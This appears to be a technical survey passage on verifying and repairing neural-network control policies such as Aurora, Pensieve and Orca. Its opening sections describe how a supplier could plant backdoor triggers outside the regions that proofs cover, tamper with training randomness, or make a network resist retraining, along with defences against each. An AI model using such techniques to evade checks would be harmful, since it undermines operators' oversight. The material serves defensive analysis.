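Even a small policy can contain a cruder backdoor that uses no cryptography. A trigger that depends on 40 bits of the input will appear by chance about once in a trillion random tests, so nobody would find it by testing. For a network as small as Aurora, a proof works better, because a completed proof rules out every harmful trigger in the range it covers. But the robustness proofs for Aurora covered only the middle 70 percent of each input's range, and a supplier who knew this could place the trigger outside that region.

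### What a data supplier can hide

An attacker who supplies only data has less power than one who supplies weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't hide the rule for the trigger the way a signature can. Such an attacker can plant only a rule that training can learn from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training to learn it too.

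The defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko's result also excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised, and the experiments used language models. The result doesn't directly cover a supplier who tampers with the simulator where a policy learns.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see. Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y safely, pick a random number u and compute:

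(x + u) + (y − u)

P does all three steps on random-looking numbers, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

This works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Facebook's roughly linear bitrate rule might qualify. Most policies have no list of correct actions, so nobody can check whether this condition holds.

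A more familiar defence averages the network's output over random noise added to the input. The 2022 paper shows that this can work if the noise is much larger than the change that sets off the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker targeting a particular input can corrupt the output for all the inputs near it, which makes the average wrong too.

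Uddin and colleagues tried removal on their radio controllers. They recorded normal operation, found the 20 directions in which the 160 inputs vary most, and discarded everything else from each new observation. This restored the full score when the trigger lay outside those directions, which is what the mathematics predicts. They then tested triggers that alter the same measurements the controller normally uses, and compared the method with a neural network trained to reconstruct normal observations:

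| Backdoor method | Share of the trigger outside normal variation | Score recovered by discarding directions | Score recovered by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Reconstruction did much better, but it adds a second neural network that somebody has to check. The attackers in this experiment also didn't design their triggers to survive reconstruction. Both methods depend on clean recordings. Discarding directions recovered nearly all of BadRL's score with clean recordings, but none of it when a tenth of the recordings contained the trigger.

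### Controlling the training

If the operator controls the training, a supplier has fewer places to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Their constructions show that this isn't enough, because a supplier can follow the algorithm and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers it uses. The operator has to supply those numbers, demand proof that the supplier drew them fairly, or get them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing such proofs takes the supplier considerably more work than the training.

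Training a supplied network a little further may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same outputs but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is similar in size to the original. But the operator would notice that the weights weren't changing, which is a good reason to reject the network.

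For a policy as small as Aurora, the operator can often avoid the problem by running the training in-house, with a random seed that the supplier did not choose. The supplier then can't tamper with the weights or random numbers. It could still provide poisoned data, a rigged simulator or a harmful reward function, but other engineers can read and test these files. This approach is harder when the operator is buying expertise as well as computing power, because the supplier then also chooses the training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues left that case for future work.

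## Refactoring a network and dividing it into modules

An operator who trains a policy in-house can choose its structure as well as its data. Refactoring changes a program's structure but not its behaviour. Engineers can rewrite a neural network in many ways without changing any output, so Kazak and colleagues' 2019 claim that networks can't be refactored is wrong if taken literally. But such rewrites don't make the network readable. More useful changes preserve the behaviour only approximately, so someone has to check how much the new network's behaviour differs from the old one's.

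### Changes that keep every output

In the toy network from the first section, an engineer can double the weights and constant inside neuron a, and halve the weights that c and d apply to it:

a = ReLU(2·x1 + 4·x2 + 2)
b = ReLU(−5·x1 + x2 + 2)

c = ReLU(−a + b + 1)
d = ReLU(1.5a + b − 3)

output = c − 2d

For the input (1, 1), a is now 8 instead of 4, but d is still 12 + 0 − 3 = 9 and the output is still −18. Both d and the output stay the same for every input, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Any positive factor works, although rounding can change the last digits with a factor such as 3.

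Engineers can also reorder the neurons within a layer. DeepRM has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, which can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders without changing the function the network computes. Two weight files can therefore differ in almost every number and still describe the same policy.

Removing a neuron without changing any output usually requires a limited operating range. If x1 is between 0.7 and 1 and x2 is between −1 and 1, the sum inside b is at most −3.5 + 1 + 2 = −0.5. Neuron b is then always zero, and the engineer can delete it:

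c = ReLU(−2a + 1)
d = ReLU(3a − 3)

Outside that range, the deletion changes the behaviour. At (0, 0), the original network gives −3 and the shortened one gives 0, so the engineer has to record the range along with the network.

Verification tools already use this kind of simplification. Before passing a query to Gurobi, Zangooei and colleagues use bound propagation to find neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the range. Those neurons need no on/off variable, which makes the query easier to solve.

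Neither change makes the network easier to read. A programmer who refactors a scheduler might move five lines into a function and name it "job fits in memory", because the programmer knows what those lines are for. Nobody knows what neuron a is for, and its new weights are no easier to interpret than its old ones. Deleting b leaves fewer numbers, but a reader could work through the three remaining neurons by hand only because the example network is so small. If Pensieve lost 50 of its 384 neurons, the other 334 would be as hard to interpret as before.

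An exact rewrite can even make a network harder to maintain. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues described a rebuilt network that gives the same outputs as the original but doesn't respond to further training.

### Shrinking a network and retraining it

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, gave up exact equality with the original network to get networks that a verifier could handle. An engineer lists the layers to drop or shrink, and their tool, R4V, adjusts the neighbouring layers to fit and trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. This is distillation, as with the surrogate trees, except that the result is another neural network.

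Their main example was DAVE-2, which computes a steering angle from a camera image. They wrote ten properties, each based on one test image. If no pixel value changes by more than 2, the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one. They checked the original and 16 smaller versions with a verifier called Neurify, including these:

| Version | Neurons | Mean squared difference from the original | Verification |
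|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | About 20,000 seconds per property, no answers |
| Two fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | All ten proved, each in under three hours |
| Two convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | Six proved, four unsettled |
| Three convolutional layers dropped | 74,045 | 0.008 | About 5,000 seconds per property |
| Six layers dropped | 161 | 0.062 | About 30 seconds per property |

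Neuron count is a poor guide to how hard verification is in this case. Removing two fully connected layers cut the neuron count by less than 2 percent but made all ten proofs possible, while the version with 77,933 neurons left four properties unsettled.

If the angles are in radians, a mean squared difference of 0.008 corresponds to a typical gap of about 5 degrees, and the 161-neuron version's 0.062 corresponds to about 14 degrees, which is more than the 10 degrees that the properties allow. A version with only 11 neurons had the same mean squared difference as the 161-neuron version and passed all ten properties within seconds. Both networks may have learned little more than to steer at nearly the same angle whatever the image shows. Such a network can easily pass these properties if the test images come from fairly straight roads.

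Three of the 16 versions met both of the researchers' targets, a difference below 0.01 and an answer on every property within three hours. Distilling a version took about 11 hours on average, although the researchers did not try to shorten this.

As with a surrogate, a proof about the smaller network doesn't carry over to the original, so the engineer has to deploy the smaller one or show separately that the two behave alike. A counterexample is easier to carry over if both networks take the same inputs, because the engineer can run the original on it to see whether the original has the same fault.

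### Training a smaller policy from the start

An operator who controls the training can also start with a smaller network. Zangooei and colleagues trained Pensieve with hidden layers of 128 neurons and again with layers of 64, which cut the parameters from 103,174 to 27,142. The two versions earned nearly identical rewards throughout training, but about 45 percent fewer queries went unresolved with the narrower one.

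A solver can resolve a query by finding a violation, so a resolved query does not necessarily mean that the policy is safe. Policies that earn equal rewards can also make different decisions, as Amir and colleagues found with their 16 copies of Aurora. The narrower Pensieve is therefore a different policy that needs its own tests. Still, if two policies perform equally well, the one that is easier to check is the better choice.

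A network's depth can also affect the results. Adding a third hidden layer to CMARS, the policy that divides radio capacity, led to more violations and more unresolved queries in the version with 15 possible allocations. In the version with 30, networks of both depths satisfied most queries.

Zangooei and colleagues also shortened Aurora's history from ten intervals to three, which reduced its inputs from 30 to 9. They cite the original Aurora paper's finding that two intervals work about as well as ten. Patel and colleagues lengthened the history to 15 intervals as part of the changes that steadied Aurora's throughput. A shorter history makes verification easier, but an engineer should first check that shortening it doesn't bring back a fault that the longer history helped to fix.

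### Proving that two networks agree

Shriver and colleagues measured the average difference on sample images, which can hide a large difference on a rare input. Equivalence checking instead limits the difference over a whole range of inputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two standard definitions, where N is the old network, N′ is the new one and X is the range:

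- **ε-equivalence:** |N(x) − N′(x)| < ε for every x in X.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every x in X, N and N′ give their highest score to the same option.

Aurora outputs a single number, so ε-equivalence suits it. Top-1 equivalence suits Pensieve and DeepRM, which choose from a list.

Choosing the inputs on which two networks must agree requires care. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) first requires two image classifiers to agree on every possible image, then gives a more practical version that covers only images close to a chosen set. For a policy, the check can similarly be limited to inputs within its operating range.

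The simplest method is to put both networks side by side, give them the same input, and use an ordinary verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by ε or more. Amir and colleagues measured disagreement between copies of Aurora this way, but only to within 1 unit of output. That precision was enough to rank policies, but it is too coarse to show that two are equivalent, because a difference of 1 could turn an increase in the sending rate into a decrease.

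An ordinary verifier often does badly on this task because it bounds each network separately. Suppose both inputs to the toy network range from −1 to 1, and someone rounds one weight so that 2·x2 inside a becomes 1.9·x2. Simple bound propagation gives −34 to 9 for the old output and −33.4 to 9 for the new one. These bounds alone allow the outputs to differ by as much as 43.

Differential verification bounds the difference itself, layer by layer:

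```
sum inside a    differs by 0.1·x2, so by at most 0.1
a               at most 0.1
b               0
c               at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2
d               at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3
output          at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8
```

The second line follows because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The final limit is reached at (−1, 1), where the old network outputs −17 and the new one outputs −16.2, a difference of 0.8.

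*NeuroDiff* (2020) describes a tool that tracks both the range of each neuron and the difference between matching neurons. Teuber and colleagues built a newer tool, VeryDiff, which keeps more of the connections between neurons. They tested it on pairs in which the second network was a pruned copy of the first, meaning that someone had removed parts of it and in some cases trained it further. The table shows how many ε-equivalence queries each tool settled, for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and for networks that read handwritten digits:

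| Tool | Aircraft: proved | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |

On the aircraft queries that both tools settled, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. However, α,β-CROWN found many more counterexamples on the digit networks, so it makes sense to run it first when the networks probably differ. These results are from 2024, and the general-purpose verifiers have had two more years of development.

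A proven limit on the difference between two networks also lets an engineer transfer a proof from one to the other. Suppose a small version of Aurora always stays within 0.05 of the original, and its output under heavy loss is always below −0.05. Then the original's output under heavy loss is always below zero, so it slows down too. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a similar result for policies that choose the highest score. If no score differs by more than τ between the networks, the highest score's lead over any other changes by at most 2τ, so a lead of more than 2τ in the small network guarantees the same choice in the original. The theorem takes τ as given, and proving a value for it is an equivalence query, which may be no easier than checking the original directly.

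### Where equivalence checking fails

In the worst case, equivalence checking is as hard as ordinary verification. Teuber and colleagues proved this for Top-1 equivalence, and earlier work had proved it for ε-equivalence.

Differential verification also requires the two networks to have similar weights. VeryDiff compares neurons by position, so if someone swapped neurons a and b in one copy of the toy network, it would match a with b. The copies would still compute the same function, but the bounds on the first pair would allow a gap of up to 8. Someone who knows about the swap can undo it before running the tool, but two policies trained from different random starting points have no such simple correspondence between their neurons. The method also requires the same number of layers, so it can't compare DAVE-2 with its shortened versions.

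Top-1 equivalence is difficult to prove when the old network scores one bitrate only slightly above the others, because even a very small change in the scores could reverse the choice. A bound on the difference between the two networks' scores can't rule this out, and Teuber and colleagues found that calculating it only slowed the proof. Over a large range of inputs, Top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway, because pruning almost always changes some decisions.

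One proposal is to require the new network to make the same choice only where the old network gives its preferred option a probability of at least δ. That option's score then leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. The choice stays the same if every score changes by less than half that lead, or about 1.1. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved this property for 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved it for 18.

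This definition would suit Pensieve, which outputs a probability for each bitrate. But it doesn't cover decisions where the old policy was unsure, and with δ close to 1 it may cover almost no inputs. For three of the CERN networks, neither tool could prove anything unless δ was 0.9999999.

If the new network is not equivalent to the old one, parts of the old proof may still be useful. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that records which constraints ruled out a counterexample in the original network and tries them again on a compressed version. These constraints often remained valid when compression stored the weights with fewer digits. Pruning preserved the patterns of active neurons less well, so the search took longer.

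### Splitting a trained network into modules

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, tried to give trained networks the modular structure of ordinary software. They split classifiers for four sets of small images into one module per class, such as a module that recognises the digit 5. They could then combine modules into new classifiers, or replace one module with another, without retraining. On these four tasks, the recombined networks were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

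Results were less favourable for larger networks. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) reports some loss of accuracy in every case. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends the approach to networks that carry information from one step to the next. The laboratory's overview, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), still describes an ordinary trained network as "one dense block of weights".

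Similar accuracy does not show that the modules together make the same decisions as the original network. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. On the fifth of inputs where the original network came closest to changing its answer, the modules could disagree with it at most 10 percent of the time. Each module also had to be at least 30 percent smaller than the original, and any two could overlap by at most half.

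Only one of the settings Lee and colleagues tested met all three conditions. In that setting, a language model sorted texts into 14 topics, and the modules disagreed with the original model on 5.2 percent of the difficult inputs. With the same method, disagreement reached 21 percent on a news task with four topics. The image classifiers also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that vision models often fail and language models largely pass, but the evidence for the second claim is thin because only one of the two language tasks succeeded.

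Another method shows why the limit on overlap matters. Its modules disagreed with the original network on only 1 percent of the difficult inputs, but any two modules could overlap by as much as 99 percent. The method had kept nearly the same network for every class, so the result was no more modular than the original.

Even the successful case lacked a basic benefit of modular design. The worst of the 14 modules, on its own, was wrong on about half of the difficult inputs. The complete system passed because the other modules' scores compensated for those errors. An engineer testing that module alone would reject it, and replacing another module could expose its errors.

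These studies covered classifiers, and their methods don't transfer easily to policies. Aurora has a single numerical output, so it has no classes to separate. Pensieve could have one module for each of its six bitrates, but an engineer would rather have one module that estimates the connection speed and another that prevents the buffer from emptying. A module that scores only the 750 kilobits per second bitrate does neither job alone, since the policy's choice depends on comparing all six scores.

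### Designing the parts before training

The 2019 claim about modular design is largely right for a network that is already trained. It is much weaker for a system that contains a network, because engineers can assign the duties before training.

Fugu, the video algorithm that Yan and colleagues tested on real viewers, uses its neural network only to predict when video will arrive and leaves the choice of quality to a conventional planner. Engineers can check the predictions against actual arrival times, which serve as the correct answers that Pensieve lacks. They can also review the planner as ordinary code and replace the predictor without rewriting the planner.

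Fugu performed well in the trial even with this division. But a divided system still needs to be tested as a whole, since the same design did badly with real viewers when it was trained on data from an emulator.

Dividing a network's neurons into groups is not enough to let an engineer test each group alone. Pensieve processes its six kinds of input separately before combining them, but its designers never specified what each group of neurons should compute, so there is no requirement to test a group against.

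DeepRM would benefit from a short function, written in ordinary code, that removes every job too large for the free processor and memory capacity before the network chooses. When the cluster is full, the network could then only wait, so the two requirements that DeepRM violated in that situation would hold whatever its weights were. The function would not fix DeepRM's failure to start a small job when half the cluster is free, because the network would still make that choice.

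## Repairing and retraining a policy that fails

DeepRM's failure to start a small job in a half-empty cluster comes from the network itself, so an engineer has to change the network or override it. To change it, the engineer can train it on the counterexample, change the reward, edit the weights, or retrain it with a verifier in the training loop. A later section covers overriding the policy in the conditions where it fails.

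Before choosing between repair and retraining, the engineer should check that the fault lies in the network and not in the property, the model of the environment or the input code.

### Adding the counterexample to training

With an image classifier, an engineer can add the misclassified image to the training data with its correct label. Reinforcement learning uses no labels, so the engineer needs simulated conditions that produce the observation on which the policy failed, and a reward that favours the right action there.

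For example, Aurora's property 3 requires it to slow down when at least half its packets are lost, but in the counterexample it holds its rate. Suppose Aurora is sending at twice the capacity of a link with a shallow buffer. Dividing the rate by 1.025 cuts the loss from 50 to 48.75 percent, which adds 25 points to the reward. Throughput doesn't fall, because the link is still full. Slowing down therefore already earns a higher reward, so the problem may be that training included too few links like this one.

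On a link that drops half its packets at random, however, slowing down reduces throughput without reducing the loss rate, so the reward falls. Aurora's inputs can look much the same on congested links and randomly lossy ones. Adding more congested links to the simulator will help only if they outweigh the lossy ones.

Engineers can also automate repair with a loop that verifies the network, trains it on any counterexample, and verifies it again. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this loop ends for some problems simpler than neural network repair, and that it may never end in a more general setting.

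The toy network from the first section shows how slow such a loop can be. It breaks the requirement "always below 4" at (−0.3, −0.5), where b = 3 and the output is 4. Lowering the constant inside b from 2 to 1.8 reduces the output there to 3.8, but b now equals 3 at (−0.34, −0.5), where the output is 4. Each further cut of 0.2 moves the failure, and it takes 21 cuts to remove it from the range −1 to 1. By then b is off at (0, 0), and the output there has changed from −3 to 0.

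### Properties as acceptance tests

A counterexample may also mean that training stopped too early. Eliyahu and colleagues propose using a verifier to check a list of properties during training and accepting the policy once it satisfies them. When they tried this on Aurora, the properties that failed at the end of training had failed throughout, so there was no sign that more of the same training would have fixed them.

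More training can even make a policy worse at meeting requirements. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tracked how well the congestion controller Orca met two requirements on its response to delay. As training went on, Orca's reward rose, but its score on the requirements fell.

An engineer should plot both the reward and the property results during training. If the property results are still improving, it makes sense to continue training. If they have stopped improving, the training conditions or the inputs may need to change. If they fall while the reward rises, the reward probably conflicts with the property, and the engineer can change the reward, as Eliyahu and colleagues suggest for Pensieve's excessive caution.

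A proved property holds for every input in its range, even if the policy was trained to satisfy it. A test score is less informative after training on the test cases, because the policy may do well only on those cases.

### Editing the weights

Retraining changes every weight and may take days, but a direct edit can be much smaller. In the toy network, the output is c − 2d, which equals 4 at the counterexample, where c = 4 and d = 0. Changing the formula to 0.95c − 2d lowers the output there to 3.8 and, in this case, keeps it at or below 3.8 over the whole range. The edit also changes the output at other points. At (−1, 0), where c = 8 and d = 4, the output drops from 0 to −0.4. If the output set a sending rate, the policy would now lower the rate where it used to hold it steady.

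The last layer is easy to edit because the output is linear in its weights. A weight in an earlier layer affects both neurons' values and which neurons are on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these two effects with two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The second uses the repaired weights to compute the output, with the same neurons on as in the first.

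If Δ is the list of changes to one layer of the second copy, the new output at an input x is exactly

N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ

where J shows how strongly each change affects the output at x. Each requirement on a failed input becomes an inequality in Δ. A standard linear programming solver then finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can.

In the paper's example, a network with one input gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. The solver changes one weight by 0.6 and another by about 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. But the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where a neuron switches on. The original output was −1 there, with no jump. For a controller, a jump like this could break a robustness property that held before the repair.

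The method can also repair a whole region of inputs. The second copy is linear wherever the same neurons are on, so a requirement that holds at the corners of such an area holds throughout it. The tool finds all the corners and repairs them together, checking each border from both sides.

Finding the corners is practical only for regions with one or two dimensions. Aurora's property 3 covers 30 inputs, so an engineer could repair only slices of it, such as the line on which all ten sending ratios rise together from 2 to 10. The solver also can't handle constraints joined by "or". DeepRM is allowed to start any of five small jobs, so the engineer would have to decide in advance which one it should start at each corner.

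### What a repair leaves broken

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which broke a safety property with five inputs. They chose ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations and repaired the last layer in 21 seconds. They compared this with fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a small set of examples:

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
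|---|---|---|
| Sampled points in the slices that are wrong (3 before) | 0 | 181 |
| Counterexamples elsewhere that remain, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct points elsewhere that became wrong, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |

The repair is guaranteed on the ten slices, but 290 counterexamples remain, so the full property is still false. The repair broke none of the sampled points that were already correct, though it may have broken others.

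On other tasks, the repairs lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 pictures, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for fine-tuning. With handwritten digits obscured by fog, the better of two fine-tuning settings raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 points, while the best repair raised it by 46. That setting also lowered accuracy on clear images by only 3.2 points, compared with 5.9 for the repair.

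The solver minimises the change in the weights, not the change in behaviour. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, as the rescaled toy network showed, so the "smallest" repair depends partly on how the weights are scaled.

A repaired network with two copies is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network, so the verifier and the deployed program may both need changes. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites a later method by Thakur that preserves the original architecture. Another successor, REASSURE, adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains a failure. You, Mo and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* that REASSURE needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, but DeepRM has only two because it has a single hidden layer.

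You et al. compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. Methods that retrained the whole model raised accuracy by 0.17 percent on average, while those that changed chosen layers lowered it by 0.50 percent and those that changed chosen neurons lowered it by 1.01 percent. No method gave the best repairs while also preserving robustness, fairness and the original model's correct answers. None of the methods was tested on a policy, but the results are a reason not to assume that small edits are safe.

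### Canopy

A failed proof shows only that the policy is wrong, which gives the training program little to learn from. Canopy, the congestion controller that Chen and colleagues tested against an adversary, instead uses a verifier to score how close the policy comes to meeting a requirement. Yang and colleagues first called the method C3 and later Canopy.

It builds on Orca, which leaves most decisions to the hand-written algorithm Cubic. Cubic computes a congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit without an acknowledgement. At regular intervals, Orca's neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1 and adjusts the window:

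new window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The network can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter of its size or quadruple it. Yang and colleagues found a case in which Cubic computed a window above 100 on a link with little delay, and Orca repeatedly cut it below 50. In another case, errors of at most 5 percent in the measured delay made Orca leave much of the link unused.

They wrote two requirements, using a scale for queuing delay that runs from 0 to 1:

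- **Performance:** If recent delays were all at least 0.75, the window must not grow. If they were all at most 0.25, it must not shrink.
- **Robustness:** An error of up to 5 percent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 percent.

They trained a separate controller for each. At every training step, the verifier replaces the recorded delays with a range and leaves the other inputs at their observed values. It then uses simple bound propagation to compute the lowest and highest possible window. These bounds are loose, so the tool splits the range of delays into five slices and bounds each one separately.

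The resulting score is the share of the computed range that the requirement permits, although the paper calls it a distance. A score of 1 means that the verifier has proved the requirement, and 0 means that the two ranges don't overlap.

As an example, suppose the last window was 100 packets, Cubic now suggests 110, and there is only one slice. For low delays, bound propagation gives a between −0.2 and 0.3:

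```
multiplier          0.758 to 1.516
new window          83.4 to 166.7
change              −16.6 to +66.7
permitted change    0 or more
score               66.7 / 83.4 = 0.80
```

For high delays, suppose a lies between −0.5 and −0.1. The new window is then between 55 and 95.8, so it always shrinks and the score is 1. The verifier's reward is the average of the two, 0.90. Training combines it with Orca's own reward R, which rises with throughput and falls with loss and delay:

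total reward = (1 − λ)·R + λ·(verifier's reward)

With λ = 0.25, the value that worked best, and R = 0.6, the total is 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675. The score rises as more of the low-delay range moves above zero, even before the policy fully meets the requirement. The score is less helpful when the whole range is forbidden, because the range then scores 0 whether it is just outside the limit or far outside it.

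### What the training achieved and what it cost

Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 artificial traces of changing bandwidth and four recorded ones. At each step they cut the range of delays into 50 slices and counted how many the verifier could certify:

| Requirement | C3 | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not enlarge the window | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Low delay: do not shrink the window | 67–75% | 14–43% |

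C3 had all 50 slices certified at 50 to 66 percent of steps for high delay, 62 to 71 percent for low delay, and 44 to 70 percent for robustness, where Orca had less than 5 percent.

The verifier varied only the delays, so each certificate counted in these percentages applies only to the loss, throughput and other values recorded at that moment. An uncertified slice isn't necessarily a violation, because loose bounds can make a correct policy fail verification. C3's training rewarded networks for which these bounds are tight, and Orca's didn't, so part of the gap may reflect how easy each network is to bound.

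Measured behaviour also improved in Yang and colleagues' tests. The controller trained for performance cut 95th-percentile delay by 7 to 38 percent compared with Orca when router buffers were small, and by 29 to 78 percent when they were large. When the measured delay had errors of up to 5 percent, Orca lost up to 18 percent of its utilisation, while the controller trained for robustness lost at most 2 percent.

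The effect on average performance varied. On links with large buffers and highly variable bandwidth, the performance controller used 7.5 percent less of the capacity than Orca, but with small buffers it used slightly more. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42 percent and utilisation by 10.1 percent. Training was about a fifth as fast as Orca's, at 6.2 rounds a second compared with 29.6.

Later tests by Chen and colleagues are less favourable to Canopy. On its worst trace, Canopy lost less utilisation than Orca, but only because it started from a lower level; it did not use more of the link under attack. Utilisation is only a partial test of Canopy's requirements, which concern delay and measurement errors.

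C3 also can't handle requirements that span a sequence of decisions, because it has no model of how the computer network responds to them. It could learn not to shrink the window when delay is low, but the verifier's reward can't directly require that a sender stuck at a low rate eventually recovers.

### Checking everything again

Further training can invalidate an earlier proof, as Zangooei and colleagues found with Pensieve. All the network's decisions depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one decision can worsen another that the engineer had already checked.

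Every change therefore requires rechecking all the properties, including those that seem unrelated to the fault. The engineer can first run the new policy on all the saved counterexamples, which takes seconds. If it passes, the engineer can move on to the adversarial traces and then the proofs. Copies saved earlier in training are also worth checking, because one that earns nearly the same reward as the final copy and satisfies more properties may be better to deploy.

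The negative flip rate, used by You et al., is the share of test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. One repair method, Editable Training, had a rate of about 12 percent on a set of small images. The measure also works for policies, where an engineer can count the recorded observations on which the old version satisfied a requirement and the new one breaks it.

Zohra and Johnson found that existing tools mainly support building and training networks, and do little to explain why one fails. Their four interviewees tracked training with dashboards, but also relied on print statements and small tests. One, a researcher, had written scripts that record the details of every failure in a table, which is a simple way to build a set of regression tests. The same interviewee found that a model did badly on names associated with one ethnicity, and retrained it with additional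 datasets containing many such names.

The interviewees were sceptical of a single tool that would test, debug and repair a network automatically. One pointed out that such a tool has to make many assumptions and becomes less useful as soon as one of them fails. Another interview study, described by You et al., found that companies had not adopted the published repair methods. Practitioners doubted that the evaluations of these methods were sound and feared that a repair would damage other properties of the network.

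### Designing a policy that is easier to verify

Engineers have to redo the proofs after every repair, so they can save time by choosing a design that is easy to verify before training begins. A smaller network with fewer inputs helps, as it did for the narrower Pensieve.

Eliyahu and colleagues advise against inputs that depend closely on one another, such as Pensieve's throughputs and download times. Dropping the eight download times would leave 17 inputs and remove the awkward equation that links them to the throughputs. An engineer would have to retrain the policy without them to see how much performance it loses.

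Most verifiers support the ReLU activation function, which consists of two straight pieces, but many can't handle a curve such as the hyperbolic tangent that Aurora originally used. The version of Aurora retrained with ReLU earned similar rewards. A designer who uses ReLU from the start can verify the same network that will be deployed.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, go further. They divide the input space into boxes and train a neural network to choose a linear formula for each one. The network receives only the limits of the box, so every input inside it gets the same formula. In an example with two inputs, the formula for the box where both lie between −2 and 0 is roughly:

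action = −0.17 − 1.74·x1 − 1.82·x2

After training, an engineer can extract all the formulas and verify them without approximating a network. On simulated physical control tasks, this made verification up to 438 times faster, and the policies performed comparably to ordinary networks. The action can jump where boxes meet. In the example, the four formulas give actions between −0.17 and −0.30 at the point where their boxes touch.

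The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range in half gives 512 boxes for the version of Aurora with nine inputs, but more than a billion for the original with 30.

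## From the verified model to the running program

Before deploying a verified policy, engineers usually convert it to another file format, compile it for the hardware, and connect it to a program that supplies its inputs and acts on its output. Any of these steps can change what the policy does, but the proof covers only the version the verifier received.

### Variants and conversions

Eliyahu and colleagues verified variants of the published networks, so their proofs don't automatically cover the originals. Suppose a proof shows that their deterministic Pensieve never picks 4,300 kilobits per second in some situation. The original, which chooses at random, could still pick it almost half the time in that situation. An operator who wants the guarantee has to switch off the random choice.

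DeepRM also changed format when Eliyahu and colleagues converted it from the Theano library, for which it was written, to TensorFlow. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how such conversions can go wrong. Some exporters record the operations a model performs on one sample input, so if the code contains a branch, the exported file may include only the path that the sample took. Exchange formats also come in numbered versions, and two programs may interpret the same file differently.

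An engineer can catch gross errors by running the verified model and the deployed program on a few thousand recorded observations and every saved counterexample, then comparing their outputs. Differences of around one in a million are probably rounding errors, but larger ones need an explanation.

TorchLean uses a single definition of the network, written in the proof language Lean, for both running and verifying it, which avoids one conversion. However, the proofs don't cover its fast GPU routines, and an operator who runs the policy on other software still has to convert it.

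### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed program usually stores each number in 32 bits, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, this format can represent only multiples of 8. The order of a sum therefore matters:

100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 = 0
100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 = 1

If this sum were Aurora's output, the first order would hold the sending rate and the second would raise it by 2.5 percent.

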